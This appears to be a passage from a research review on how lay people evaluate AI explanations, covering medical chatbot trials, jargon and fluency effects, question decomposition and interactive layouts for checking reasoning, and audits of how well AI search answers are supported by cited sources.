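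When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

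In conversation, the models' replies included a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, because the models often lacked information or misinterpreted what they had. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete, and in seven of those the user added symptoms later. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the range of the model's answers.

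Participants then picked out the correct suggestions only slightly better than if they had chosen at random. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct.

Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Neither could have known from their own conversation that slightly different wording would produce the opposite advice. Another participant justified a choice by saying the AI "seemed pretty confident". A few were more careful. One appears to have withheld some details and used them to test the model's suggestions, and others steered the conversation away from mistakes.

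The researchers collected the data in 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms. They also didn't vary the explanations, so the experiment can't show whether another display would have helped people choose. The results do show that testing a model alone poorly predicts how well people will do with it. When language models played the patients, they named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results didn't predict which scenarios people would find hard. The electricity experiments of Lukassen and colleagues also used language models in place of lay readers, so their findings call for similar caution.

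### What lay readers go by

Readers who can't judge an explanation's content can still notice its vocabulary, fluency and length. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, studied technical vocabulary in nine experiments with 6,698 people. They first tested circular explanations, which only restate what they are supposed to explain. One explained why some sweets give off light when crushed by saying "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". Another version added jargon about colliding "charged leptons" and "electromagnetic waves". People found circular explanations more satisfying with jargon, but no easier to understand, and they found them harder to understand when jargon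 replaced ordinary words. Jargon did not improve explanations that already described each step from cause to effect.

The researchers think people notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume the technical term fills it. For example, a reader may accept that burning scented candles causes bladder cancer through "base excision repair mechanisms" without knowing what these are. In support of this, people saw fewer gaps in circular explanations with jargon, and invented words such as "dryholysis" also made such explanations more satisfying. Jargon made the writer seem more expert too, but this can't be the whole reason, because it did the same for complete explanations without making them more satisfying.

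These experiments measured satisfaction, and a reader who is satisfied with an explanation won't necessarily act on it. But they show how a poor explanation could satisfy a lay reader. For example, "The drugs are unsafe together because of a pharmacodynamic interaction" sounds like a reason, but it adds almost nothing to "The drugs are unsafe together because they interact", which is obviously empty.

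Fluency may have a similar effect. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues compared a language model's explanations with stiffer ones that a program assembled from templates. Both kinds answered questions about an AI system's decisions on loans and diabetes risk. Nine AI experts and 11 lay people rated the explanations from 1 to 5.

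| Raters and quality | Template | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 |
| Experts: factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 |
| Lay people: plausibility | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Lay people: factual correctness | 3.59 | 3.79 |

Both groups found the language model's explanations more plausible than the template versions, but only the experts clearly rated them less accurate. The experts were most critical of explanations of how much each input had contributed, in which the model sometimes misread the direction of a chart. They rated these 2.35 for correctness, compared with 4.55 for the template versions. Lay users also rated the model's versions lower, at 3.29 compared with 3.91, but that difference could be due to chance. Overall, lay users rated the language model slightly higher for accuracy, but this could also be due to chance.

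This study is too small to provide strong evidence. Raters within each group hardly agreed with one another about factual correctness, even when the researchers counted only the three most consistent people. But the results are consistent with those of the skin study. Experts may enjoy a fluent explanation as much as anyone and still notice that it is wrong.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

If lay users miss errors because they lack a relevant fact, a system could show them that fact. Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023), in *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, tested this before AI search answers were common. In one of their examples, someone asks which non-Swedish actress starred in *The Light Between Oceans*. The system answers "Alicia Vikander" and shows a paragraph about the film that names her. The answer is wrong because Vikander is Swedish, but the paragraph doesn't mention her nationality.

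The researchers showed 95 people ten answers each, three of them wrong. Some people saw only the paragraph that contained the answer, while others also saw the background they needed to check it. People without the background agreed with 61% of the wrong answers, and people with it still agreed with 47%. Both groups accepted about 88% of the right answers. A useful explanation should reduce agreement with wrong answers without reducing agreement with right ones, but few of the displays in later experiments have done this. Highlighting the relevant sentences made no further difference.

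Background also made people more confident when they were wrong. Their average confidence in mistaken judgements rose from 3.55 to 3.89 on a scale of 1 to 5. This increase is less certain than the fall in overreliance, because its p-value of 0.03 missed the stricter threshold of 0.01 that the researchers used because they ran many tests. The side effect is plausible, since people who have read more may feel that they have checked the answer.

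The researchers chose the background by hand from a dataset that marked which paragraphs each question required. A real system would have to work out what a particular user doesn't know, and might choose the wrong background. For another group, some of the background was on topic but didn't help answer the question. These people accepted only 74% of right answers, compared with 93% when the background was useful.

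### Committing to an answer first

Users could also work out their own answer before seeing the model's. The skin study tested this by having some participants give a diagnosis before seeing the AI system's prediction. The others saw the prediction immediately, then reconsidered their diagnosis with the prediction hidden.

Xu and colleagues write in their abstract that wrong AI suggestions led to worse outcomes when shown first. Their detailed results are less clear. Across all cases, the order made no significant difference to final accuracy for either lay people or doctors. Seeing the AI's suggestion first increased the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but this was not significant after adjustment. Among doctors given written explanations, the share rose by 19 points. Even the larger figure is hard to interpret because the measure does not separate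 deference from lack of knowledge.

The researchers nevertheless recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. Spitzer and colleagues cite contrary research, in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis but hardly helped afterwards. Both findings could be true, because people who have already committed to an answer may be more likely to reject advice, whether it is right or wrong. The better order would then depend on how often the model is right and how much the person knows.

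Lay users often have no answer to commit to, but they can still try to explain the matter themselves. In one of Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, people read a circular explanation and then wrote their own. Afterwards, they were less satisfied with the original if it contained jargon, and slightly more satisfied if it didn't. Someone who tries to explain why two painkillers shouldn't be taken together may discover that they have only learned the phrase "pharmacodynamic interaction", which would be a good reason to ask a pharmacist. The experiment didn't test whether people then rejected more wrong answers.

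## Breaking a request into steps: methods and experiments with readers

A lay user who can't judge a whole answer may still be able to judge its parts. Decomposition splits a request into smaller questions or steps, which a model handles one by one. Decomposition methods differ in the input the model receives at each step and in whether the user can intervene.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which of two phone contracts is cheaper over two years. Contract A costs £100 upfront and £20 a month. Contract B costs nothing upfront and £23 a month, but the monthly price rises by £3 after the first year. A comes to £580 and B to £588. Someone who overlooked the price rise would calculate £552 for B and choose the wrong contract.

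### Five ways to split a question

The simplest method is a single chain of steps. The question comes with an instruction such as "Let's think step by step", and the model works through the costs and reaches an answer in one continuous text.

Plan-and-solve prompting tells the model to pick out the relevant quantities and write a plan before it calculates anything. The reader can then see the approach separately from the arithmetic.

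In the first pass of least-to-most prompting, the model lists simpler subquestions in the order in which it needs the answers. In the second, it answers them one at a time, with the earlier answers available to it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) used a version with at most six subquestions, each with a reminder of what the model had already worked out.

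In factored decomposition, the model answers each subquestion in a separate context, without access to the user's original question or the other subquestions. According to *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, the model starts with a list of subquestions, some of which depend on the answers to others. It answers those that don't depend on missing answers, inserts the results into the remaining subquestions, and repeats this until it has enough to answer the original question. It receives the original question again only after this, along with all the subquestions and their answers.

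With an editable plan, the model writes its plan and stops. The user can change, add or delete steps before the model carries them out.

| Method | What the user might see |
|---|---|
| Single chain | "A is 100 + 24 × 20 = 580. B is 12 × 23 + 12 × 26 = 588. A is cheaper." |
| Plan-and-solve | "Plan: list every charge, total each contract over 24 months, compare. Solution: A is 100 + 480 = 580..." |
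| Least-to-most | "What does A cost over two years? £580. What does B cost in its first year? £276. In its second? £312. Which total is lower? A's." |
| Separate contexts | "What do 12 months at £23 and 12 months at £26 cost in total? £588." |
| Editable plan | "1. Add up the upfront charges. 2. Multiply each monthly price by 24. 3. Compare." The user corrects step 2 to include the price rise. |

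Running each step in a separate context can keep out irrelevant influences. If the user had added "B is cheaper, isn't it?", that remark would be left out of the context in which the model works out what each contract costs. All five methods split the work before or during the answer, unlike methods that split a finished answer into atomic claims.

### How errors add up

The more steps a chain has, the more likely it is to contain an error. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, the errors are independent and the answer depends on every step, the whole chain is right 0.95¹⁰ of the time, or about 60%. With twenty steps, this falls to about 36%. For a ten-step chain to be right 90% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99% of the time. Actual accuracy may be higher, because models sometimes correct their own mistakes.

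Readers can also make such corrections if the steps are visible. A reader who found and fixed four out of five wrong steps would raise each step's reliability from 95% to 99%, and the chain's from 60% to 90%. One of the experiments below found that people can locate errors about that well in school arithmetic.

But checking each step doesn't help if the model has split the question wrongly. For the phone contracts, it might use three steps: work out what A costs over 24 months, work out what B costs over the same period at its starting price, and compare the totals. It could get all three right and still recommend the wrong contract. A reader would find no mistake in any line, because the mistake is a missing step about price rises. In the experiment described earlier, where researchers planted mistakes in a model's reasoning, readers also overlooked missing steps more often than any other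 kind of mistake.

Bad splits were common in at least one older system. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) used factual claims that GPT-3.5 had split into three parts. One researcher reviewed 40 candidates, and the team kept 15 whose parts were the right ones to check. Bad splits may be less common in general, because the 40 included an unusually high share of claims that the system had judged wrongly, and newer models are probably better at splitting claims.

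When a model answers each subquestion in a separate context, it can't answer "What does B cost in its second year?" if it hasn't seen the contract. The model in *Question Decomposition* sometimes wrote subquestions like this, failed to get an answer and then asked them again without rewording them. Its subquestions and answers also sometimes supported more than one option.

### From factored cognition to separate contexts

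Ought, a research non-profit, developed this approach under the name "factored cognition". Its founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, proposed in 2018 that people or machines could do complex thinking by splitting it into small, mostly independent tasks. The phone contracts are easy to split, because nobody needs A's price to work out B's. The question of whether to leave a job is harder to split, because someone's savings affect how much the salary matters, and their health affects how much the savings matter.

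Ought later urged developers to "supervise process, not outcomes". A developer who rewards a model only for good results has to score those results, which may take years to appear. People can immediately judge steps that they understand. But judging steps only works if they actually produce the answer, and in the tests on models described earlier, they often did not.

*Question Decomposition*, a 2023 paper by Anthropic researchers, tested whether decomposition would strengthen that link. The researchers gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to an assistant model with the same base as Claude 1.3. Some questions covered school science or common misconceptions, and others required the model to combine facts, such as whether one band had formed before another. In one test, the researchers inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning to see whether its answer changed. In another, they added a remark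 from the user suggesting a wrong answer.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | Fall in accuracy after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one text | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

When the model wrote its reasoning as subquestions, the user's suggestion lowered its accuracy even more than when it reasoned in a single chain. Accuracy fell much less when the model answered the subquestions without seeing the suggestion. It still fell by 9.2 points, possibly because the model sees the user's whole message again in the last stage. A different bias, in which the right option in every worked example was A, had little effect on any of the three methods.

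The second column shows that when the researchers inserted a mistake into a single chain, the answer usually stayed the same, so a reader who finds a wrong step learns little about whether the answer is wrong. With separate subquestions, the answer changed a third of the time, so a wrong step is a better sign that the answer is wrong.

Separate contexts reduced accuracy by about four points compared with a single chain, but the model still did slightly better than it did without any reasoning (79.7%). The researchers thought further training might reduce this loss. Their results come from one model that is now more than three years old, so the size of the trade-off today is uncertain.

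The format may still affect how well newer models do. Lim and colleagues gave 140 problems to GPT-5 in six formats, and it answered only 27 of the problems correctly in all six. They do not break this figure down by format, and none of the formats used separate contexts, so the result can't show how much decomposition reduces accuracy.

### Which format helps readers find mistakes?

Lim and colleagues used those 27 problems to test the formats on 50 students recruited from university classes. The problems covered school arithmetic, logic and factual questions with background text. Besides the single chain, plan-and-solve and least-to-most, the formats included a direct answer, five chains with a majority vote, and a solution based on a reusable template.

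Each student saw one of the problems in all six formats and looked for errors. Some versions were correct, and in others the researchers had planted a wrong calculation or a false premise. At the end, the students chose the format they had found most helpful overall.

| Format | False alarms on correct versions | Planted errors noticed | Right step chosen | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
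| Single chain | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 11 |
| Plan-and-solve | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 13 |
| Least-to-most | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 11 |
| Template | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 7 |
| Five chains with a vote | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 0 |
| Direct answer | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 |

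Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer planned and decomposed formats but verify better with a single chain. The counts are too small to support much of this. Least-to-most had nearly three times the false-alarm rate of the single chain, but the difference is only three students. If the two formats were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.24). The researchers also counted "I cannot determine" as a false alarm, although students who chose it had not claimed to see an error.

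The difference in locating errors is even smaller. Of the students who picked out a step, one chose the wrong step with the single chain and two did with least-to-most. Students located 21 of the 24 planted errors with the single chain and 19 of 26 with least-to-most, a difference that could also easily be due to chance.

Students did clearly better with the single chain than with plan-and-solve, where they chose the right step only 12 times out of 21. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.004), although this is the most striking of several possible comparisons. Errors may be harder to locate in a plan-and-solve answer because the same figure can appear in both the plan and the calculation.

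The comparison was also uneven. On factual questions, the researchers planted errors only in the least-to-most and template formats, so every planted error in a single chain concerned arithmetic or logic. Because the students saw the same problem six times, they could spot an error by comparing versions, which a chatbot user with one answer can't do.

Students' overall preferences were nearly even, with 13 votes for plan-and-solve and 11 each for least-to-most and the single chain. Their answers to specific questions were less evenly split. Asked which format made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, 16 chose plan-and-solve, 15 least-to-most and four the single chain. But 21 chose the single chain as the clearest account of how the model had solved the problem, while 11 chose plan-and-solve and six least-to-most. The more structured formats seem to have given some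 students confidence without making the solution easier to follow.

The students also had trouble telling which steps mattered. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on the most important step was 0.30 for the single chain and 0.19 for least-to-most. A reader with only a few minutes to check an answer would want to start with the step that decides it, but numbered subquestions did not make that step stand out.

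Steps of any kind may also discourage checking. Students rated whether they would verify the reasoning before making a real decision, from 1 (definitely) to 5 (not at all). The average was 1.84 for a direct answer and between 2.30 and 2.64 for the other formats.

### Interactive layouts

A different layout may make the same steps easier to check. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this with 125 undergraduates in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. Each student checked ten solutions to school arithmetic problems, such as finding the area of a bathroom from the number of six-inch tiles along each side. Nine contained an error, and students had to say which step was wrong.

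One group read the solutions as ordinary text. The other three used interactive layouts that kept the question and a summary of its key figures beside the solution. Each quantity had its own colour throughout the question, the summary and the steps. The layouts presented the solution as a chain of text, lines of simple code or a diagram with arrows between the quantities.

| Layout | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Average time per solution |
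|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Readers did significantly better on both measures of accuracy with each interactive layout than with ordinary text, but the differences in time were not significant. The three interactive layouts did not differ significantly from one another. The paper gives the same overall test result for accuracy, error location and time, which is probably a copying mistake, but it also gives separate comparisons for each layout.

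Someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than the average in any group. The accuracy figures therefore can't show whether the interactive layouts made students better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones or only more suspicious. The figures for identifying the wrong step are better evidence, because students can't locate a mistake among four to seven steps through suspicion alone. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often students call correct solutions wrong.

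Zhou and colleagues did not test the features separately, so it is unclear which of them helped, but they did ask students to rate them. Among students who used the diagram, 97% were positive or neutral about seeing one step at a time, and 85% about having the question alongside the solution. Only 57% of those who used the code layout, which did not show its steps one at a time, were positive or neutral about that feature. But they found errors about as well as students with interactive text, so showing one step at a time may matter less than the students thought. The other features, which link each step back to the question, have a more obvious use, because a reader who sees "24 × £23" beside a contract that mentions a price rise has a better chance of noticing the problem.

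Layout can also make a long reasoning trace easier to follow. In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) used a second model to sort DeepSeek R1's traces into phases, such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and checking it. Their tool, ReTrace, shows a short summary of each phase, either in boxes or along a timeline, and readers can click through to the original text.

Eighteen people each read three traces, one as plain text and one in each of the two layouts. They summarized the model's strategy better with the layouts, scoring a median of 1.5 out of 2, compared with 1 for plain text. They also found the boxes less demanding than plain text. Seventeen of the 18 preferred one of the layouts, and one person compared the plain trace to "a book without chapters". Several were surprised by how much of the trace was checking. Checking made up 65% and 88% of R1's steps in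 the arithmetic and reading problems, respectively.

The layouts did not help people judge the answers. Seventeen of the 18 judged the answer correctly with plain text, 17 with the boxes and 16 with the timeline. But the problems were so easy that there was almost no room for improvement. One was to find how many hair clips someone had sold in two months if she sold 48 in the first and half as many in the second. Readers could work this out without looking at the trace.

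### Plans that users can edit

Layouts help readers find a mistake after the model has made it, but an editable plan may let them prevent it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an assistant that ran on GPT-3.5. The six simulated tasks included paying off a credit card, booking a television repair and changing an alarm.

The assistant wrote a numbered plan for each task and then turned each main step into one action, such as a bank transfer. If a step described two actions, the assistant might carry out only one of them. Some participants could edit the plan, for example by splitting such a step in two. Some could approve or correct each action before the assistant continued. Some could do both, and others could do neither.

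Users who took part could repair faulty plans and actions, and the assistant then did better on the tasks. In some tasks, though, users made the plan worse. Taking part also did not make people better at telling which results to trust. The researchers think plausible plans led people to trust the assistant when it was wrong. Taking part required considerable mental effort and made users less confident in their decisions.

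Editing can't improve a plan that is already correct and may make it worse, so the benefit of editing depends on how often the model's plans are faulty. In this experiment, the plan was faulty in all three tasks that people considered risky and correct in the other three. The results therefore can't show whether people edit more carefully when more is at stake or only find more to fix when the plan is faulty.

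Everyone in the experiment could understand what the assistant was supposed to do, but a lay user who doesn't know that phone contracts often include price rises won't add the missing step. Lay users do know their own circumstances, however. If a plan began with "Look up the usual dose of aspirin for a headache", someone who takes a small daily aspirin for the heart could correct it without medical knowledge. Corrections like this may be the best use of an editable plan for lay users, though the experiment did not test them.

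### Subjects the reader does not know

The students in Zhou and colleagues' experiment checked mathematics they had learned as children. The researchers acknowledge that their results mainly apply to people who understand the subject, but they also expect the most successful designs to work for medical diagnosis, which the experiment didn't test. A lay user could follow colours and arrows to see where a number came from and still not know which disease a symptom indicates.

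The fact-checking experiment in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* comes closer to testing people on an unfamiliar subject. Its 233 participants judged ten claims that few people could assess from memory. GPT-3.5 had split one claim, about the moth *Teldenia strigosa*, into three parts: who described the moth and when, where it lives, and how long its forewings are. For each part, a search program supplied three Wikipedia passages, and another model used them to judge whether that part was true. The system's final verdict was right on seven of the ten claims.

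Participants first used the passages to judge each claim, then saw the system's verdict and could change their minds. Some judged the whole claim at once, with all the passages on one page. Others judged its three parts one by one before seeing the system's answers to them.

Going through the parts did not improve overall accuracy or make people's reliance on the system more appropriate. It helped only when the system's verdict was wrong, as it was for the moth. People who worked through the parts relied less on the system overall, and the researchers warn that these people may have rejected some good advice. A general loss of trust could explain much of this pattern, because it would help on the three wrong verdicts and hurt on the seven right ones.

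People who judged the parts more accurately also relied on the final verdict more appropriately, which is some evidence that they did more than become suspicious. But careful readers would probably do better at both, so this doesn't show that the parts caused the improvement.

The researchers also asked one group to rate how useful each passage was, hoping they would read more closely. Rating the passages made the group's final decisions worse, and the researchers suspect that the extra work overloaded them. Readers already had nine passages to read for every claim, three for each of its three parts, which is far more than most people would read to check a chatbot's answer.

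Decomposition helped with the moth because it turned questions about an obscure insect into questions that anyone could answer by reading. Someone who has never heard of *Teldenia strigosa* can still look for a wing length in a paragraph. The same applies to the phone contracts if each step shows the clause that contains the price. But even in this experiment, two of the ten claims included a part that participants could neither confirm nor refute from the passages.

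## Audits of AI search answers and their sources

Few users will read several pages to check one answer, but researchers can have a language model do this for thousands of answers. Such a study is called an audit, and it tests whether the pages cited in an AI search answer contain the information in the answer. It usually has four steps:

1. *Collect answers.* Researchers send the system many queries and save each answer and the pages it links to.
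2. *Split the answers.* A language model rewrites each answer as a list of atomic claims.
3. *Compare.* A model checks each claim against the text of the cited pages and labels it.
4. *Check by hand.* People repeat the last two steps on a small sample to find out how often the model gets them wrong.

Researchers split answers into claims because one sentence can be partly right. "Ibuprofen and aspirin are both anti-inflammatories and are safe to take together" contains two true claims and a false one, which a single verdict on the sentence would hide. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method that looks for errors by comparing several answers to the same question. The method generally worked better when it scored claims than when it scored sentences.

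*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. Audits can check the first two across thousands of answers. The third depends on who is asking, as in the earlier example of a heart patient whose answer cites a page about headache tablets.

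### The 2026 audit of AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues, who counted how often AI Overviews appear, also audited what the Overviews contained. Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, they ran trending searches from 19 categories on Google, using a server in Virginia and a browser with no history. The 55,393 queries produced 7,583 Overviews. Google showed an Overview for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions (84.3% of those beginning with "how") but only 9.5% of other queries.

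The researchers then downloaded the cited pages, except those on social media and video sites. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, split the Overviews into claims and compared each claim with all the pages its Overview cited, so a claim could pass even if the supporting page was linked beside a different sentence. The model checked 98,020 claims from the 7,491 Overviews that had both claims and readable sources.

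| Result | Claims | Share | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 82,933 | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners*. A cited page states this. |
| Loosely supported | 4,271 | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m. The pages give the date and the ceremony's usual length, but not this year's end time. |
| Sources conflict | 1,367 | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film. One page gives 2023 and another 2024. |
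| Contradicted | 2,609 | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. The source describes a loop around it without entering orbit. |
| Not found | 6,840 | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS. No cited page mentions AXS. |

The last three rows add up to 11.0% of claims without consistent support. Excluding a category dominated by weather forecasts, the share of claims with support ranged from 94.8% in health to 76.9% in jobs and education.

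The health figure is encouraging, but it comes from only 74 Overviews, about 1% of the total, while sport accounted for 37%. Trending searches reflect what many people want to know on the same day, such as when a match starts, so they are unlikely to include someone's question about two packets of painkillers. The results also apply only to searches from the United States.

### What the 11% includes

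The audit measures whether a reader who opened every link would find the claim there, not whether the claim is true. Coachella may well sell tickets through AXS even though none of the cited pages mentions it. A claim can also be supported but false, if the cited page is wrong.

Some claims failed because the researchers did not have the relevant page. Of the claims that were contradicted or not found, 59.9% came from Overviews that also cited at least one social media or video page, which the researchers had not collected. If those pages supported all of these claims, the share without consistent support would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

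This lower figure is probably an underestimate, even if its assumption holds. If one page contradicts a claim and an uncollected page supports it, the audit still counts the claim as lacking consistent support because the sources conflict. Moving only the claims that were not found into the supported group gives about 6.7%.

Other pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them. In the Climate category, only 48.2% of claims had support, mainly because many Overviews gave current temperatures or chances of rain, and the forecast pages had often changed hours or days later. Overviews about school closures caused the same problem in jobs and education, where removing 12 of them raised support from 76.9% to 87.7%.

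Two people reviewed 100 verdicts from the model that checked the claims, 20 for each label, and after settling their disagreements they agreed with 98. All 60 verdicts that a claim lacked consistent support were right. The two mistakes were among the 40 verdicts that a claim had support, and in both the model overstated the support. If 5% of all the claims labeled as supported lacked consistent support, the overall rate of such claims would be about 15.5% instead of 11.0%. But in one or both mistakes the model may only have labeled loose support as clear, and 40 verdicts are too few for a precise estimate.

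The reviewers also worked from the pages the model had matched to each claim, so they might have missed a supporting passage on another cited page.

### Errors per claim and per answer

Users read whole answers, so the rate per claim does not directly show how often they will meet an unsupported claim. The Overviews contained about 13 claims each. At a rate of 11%, that makes 13 × 0.11, or about 1.4 unsupported claims per Overview. If errors were independent, the share of Overviews with at least one would be:

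1 − (1 − 0.11)¹³ = 1 − 0.22 = 78%

The actual share of Overviews with at least one unsupported claim was 58.1%, because 3,141 of the 7,491 had support for every claim. Unsupported claims tend to occur together. For example, an Overview that relies on a weather page that has since changed may have several, while another Overview has none. Overviews with unsupported claims had about 2.5 on average, and in 2.7% of all Overviews most of the claims lacked support. The Overviews also varied in length, which would bring the share somewhat below 78% even if unsupported claims occurred independently.

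The difference between the two rates explains most of an apparent conflict with an earlier study. Xu and colleagues contrast their 11% with a 2025 evaluation in which, they write, between 50% and 90% of statements were not fully supported. The study's preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), shows that this range is the share of responses with at least one unsupported statement. The Overviews' figure on the same basis is 58%, which falls inside the range.

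The table gives both rates for the two studies.

| System | Claims without support | Answers with at least one such claim |
|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews, 2026 | 11.0% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4 with web search, 2024 | 30.6% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4 without search, 2024 | 57.8% | 77.3% |
| Claude 2.1 without search, 2024 | 74.8% | 86.3% |
| Mistral Medium without search, 2024 | 78.1% | 87.6% |
| Gemini Pro without search, 2024 | 85.7% | 92.4% |

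Of the five models in the 2024 study, only GPT-4 with web search resembles an AI search product. The other four generated their links without searching the web, and between 31% and 59% of those links did not work.

GPT-4 with search had almost three times the Overviews' error rate per claim, but a smaller share of its answers contained errors. Its answers were shorter, at about six statements each, and its errors were more concentrated. More than a fifth of its answers gave no sources, so all their statements counted as unsupported. If these answers were of average length, they account for about two-thirds of its unsupported statements.

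How well sources supported the answers also depended on the kind of question. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1,200 medical questions from three sources: the Mayo Clinic's pages for patients, a reference work for doctors, and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. GPT-4 with search fully supported close to 80% of its answers to the Mayo Clinic questions, but only about 30% for the Reddit questions. The researchers suggest that the Reddit questions were more open-ended, needed several sources and sometimes rested on a mistaken premise. Lay users' own questions are probably more like the Reddit questions than the Mayo Clinic ones.

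### Whether better sources give better support

Xu and colleagues scored the cited sites for credibility on a scale from 0 to 1, using a measure that combines several sets of expert and public ratings of news sites. The sites cited in Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of results. But the first three links on the page averaged 0.75, so a user who would otherwise have opened one of the top results may not get more credible sources from the Overview.

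The researchers write in their abstract that source quality and support for claims are "largely independent". If so, Google could not fix unsupported claims just by citing better sites. This is plausible, since a model can add a detail that an excellent page does not contain. But the researchers report no direct test of it, and their figures by topic suggest some connection. The five topics with the best-supported claims (health, politics, science, business and hobbies) were all among the six with the most credible sources. Shopping and technology did worse on both. Topics differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that better sources cause better support.

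*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) also measured separately how credible the sources were and whether they supported the answers, using 100 claims on five topics prone to misinformation. Of the four assistants tested, Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o more often cited unreliable ones on sensitive topics. Measuring both matters because an answer can faithfully summarise an unreliable page and so pass a check for support alone.

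### Tests by journalists and broadcasters

Journalists have tested AI search in other ways, and their error rates measure different things. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight tools, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Gemini, and published the results in March 2025 in Columbia Journalism Review as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries.

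AI search tools were wrong more than half the time when asked to identify the sources of article excerpts, according to *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time* (Nolan, 2025). They seldom declined to answer, and some invented links or cited copies of an article instead of the original. Paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones. The researchers chose excerpts that an ordinary Google search could trace within its first three results, so the task was possible. But few people ask a chatbot to identify a quotation, and the result doesn't show how often the tools are wrong about anything else.

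The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published a broader study in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. They looked for factual errors, sourcing errors, missing context and opinion presented as fact. They called an issue significant if it could materially mislead the reader, according to a toolkit from the EBU and BBC.

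The EBU (2025) reported in a press release that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious problems with sourcing and 20% had major problems with accuracy. Gemini raised the sourcing average considerably, with significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, while the other three assistants were all below 25%. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17%.

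In February 2025, the BBC found significant issues in 51% of AI assistants' answers to questions about its own news. By October, the comparable figure had fallen to 37%, ASIS International reports. Both studies came from organisations that compete with AI assistants for audiences, and judging what could mislead a reader is more subjective than searching a page for a sentence. But journalists can also notice when an answer omits a fact, which checking individual claims can't reveal.

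More recent tests use different questions and methods, so they can't show how far these rates have changed. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, August 2026) describes a test for which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false claims. One was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots challenged the false claims more often than four search engines did. Most audits lack this comparison with ordinary search, so they can't show whether an error rate of 11% is better or worse than what the same person would have got from a page of links.

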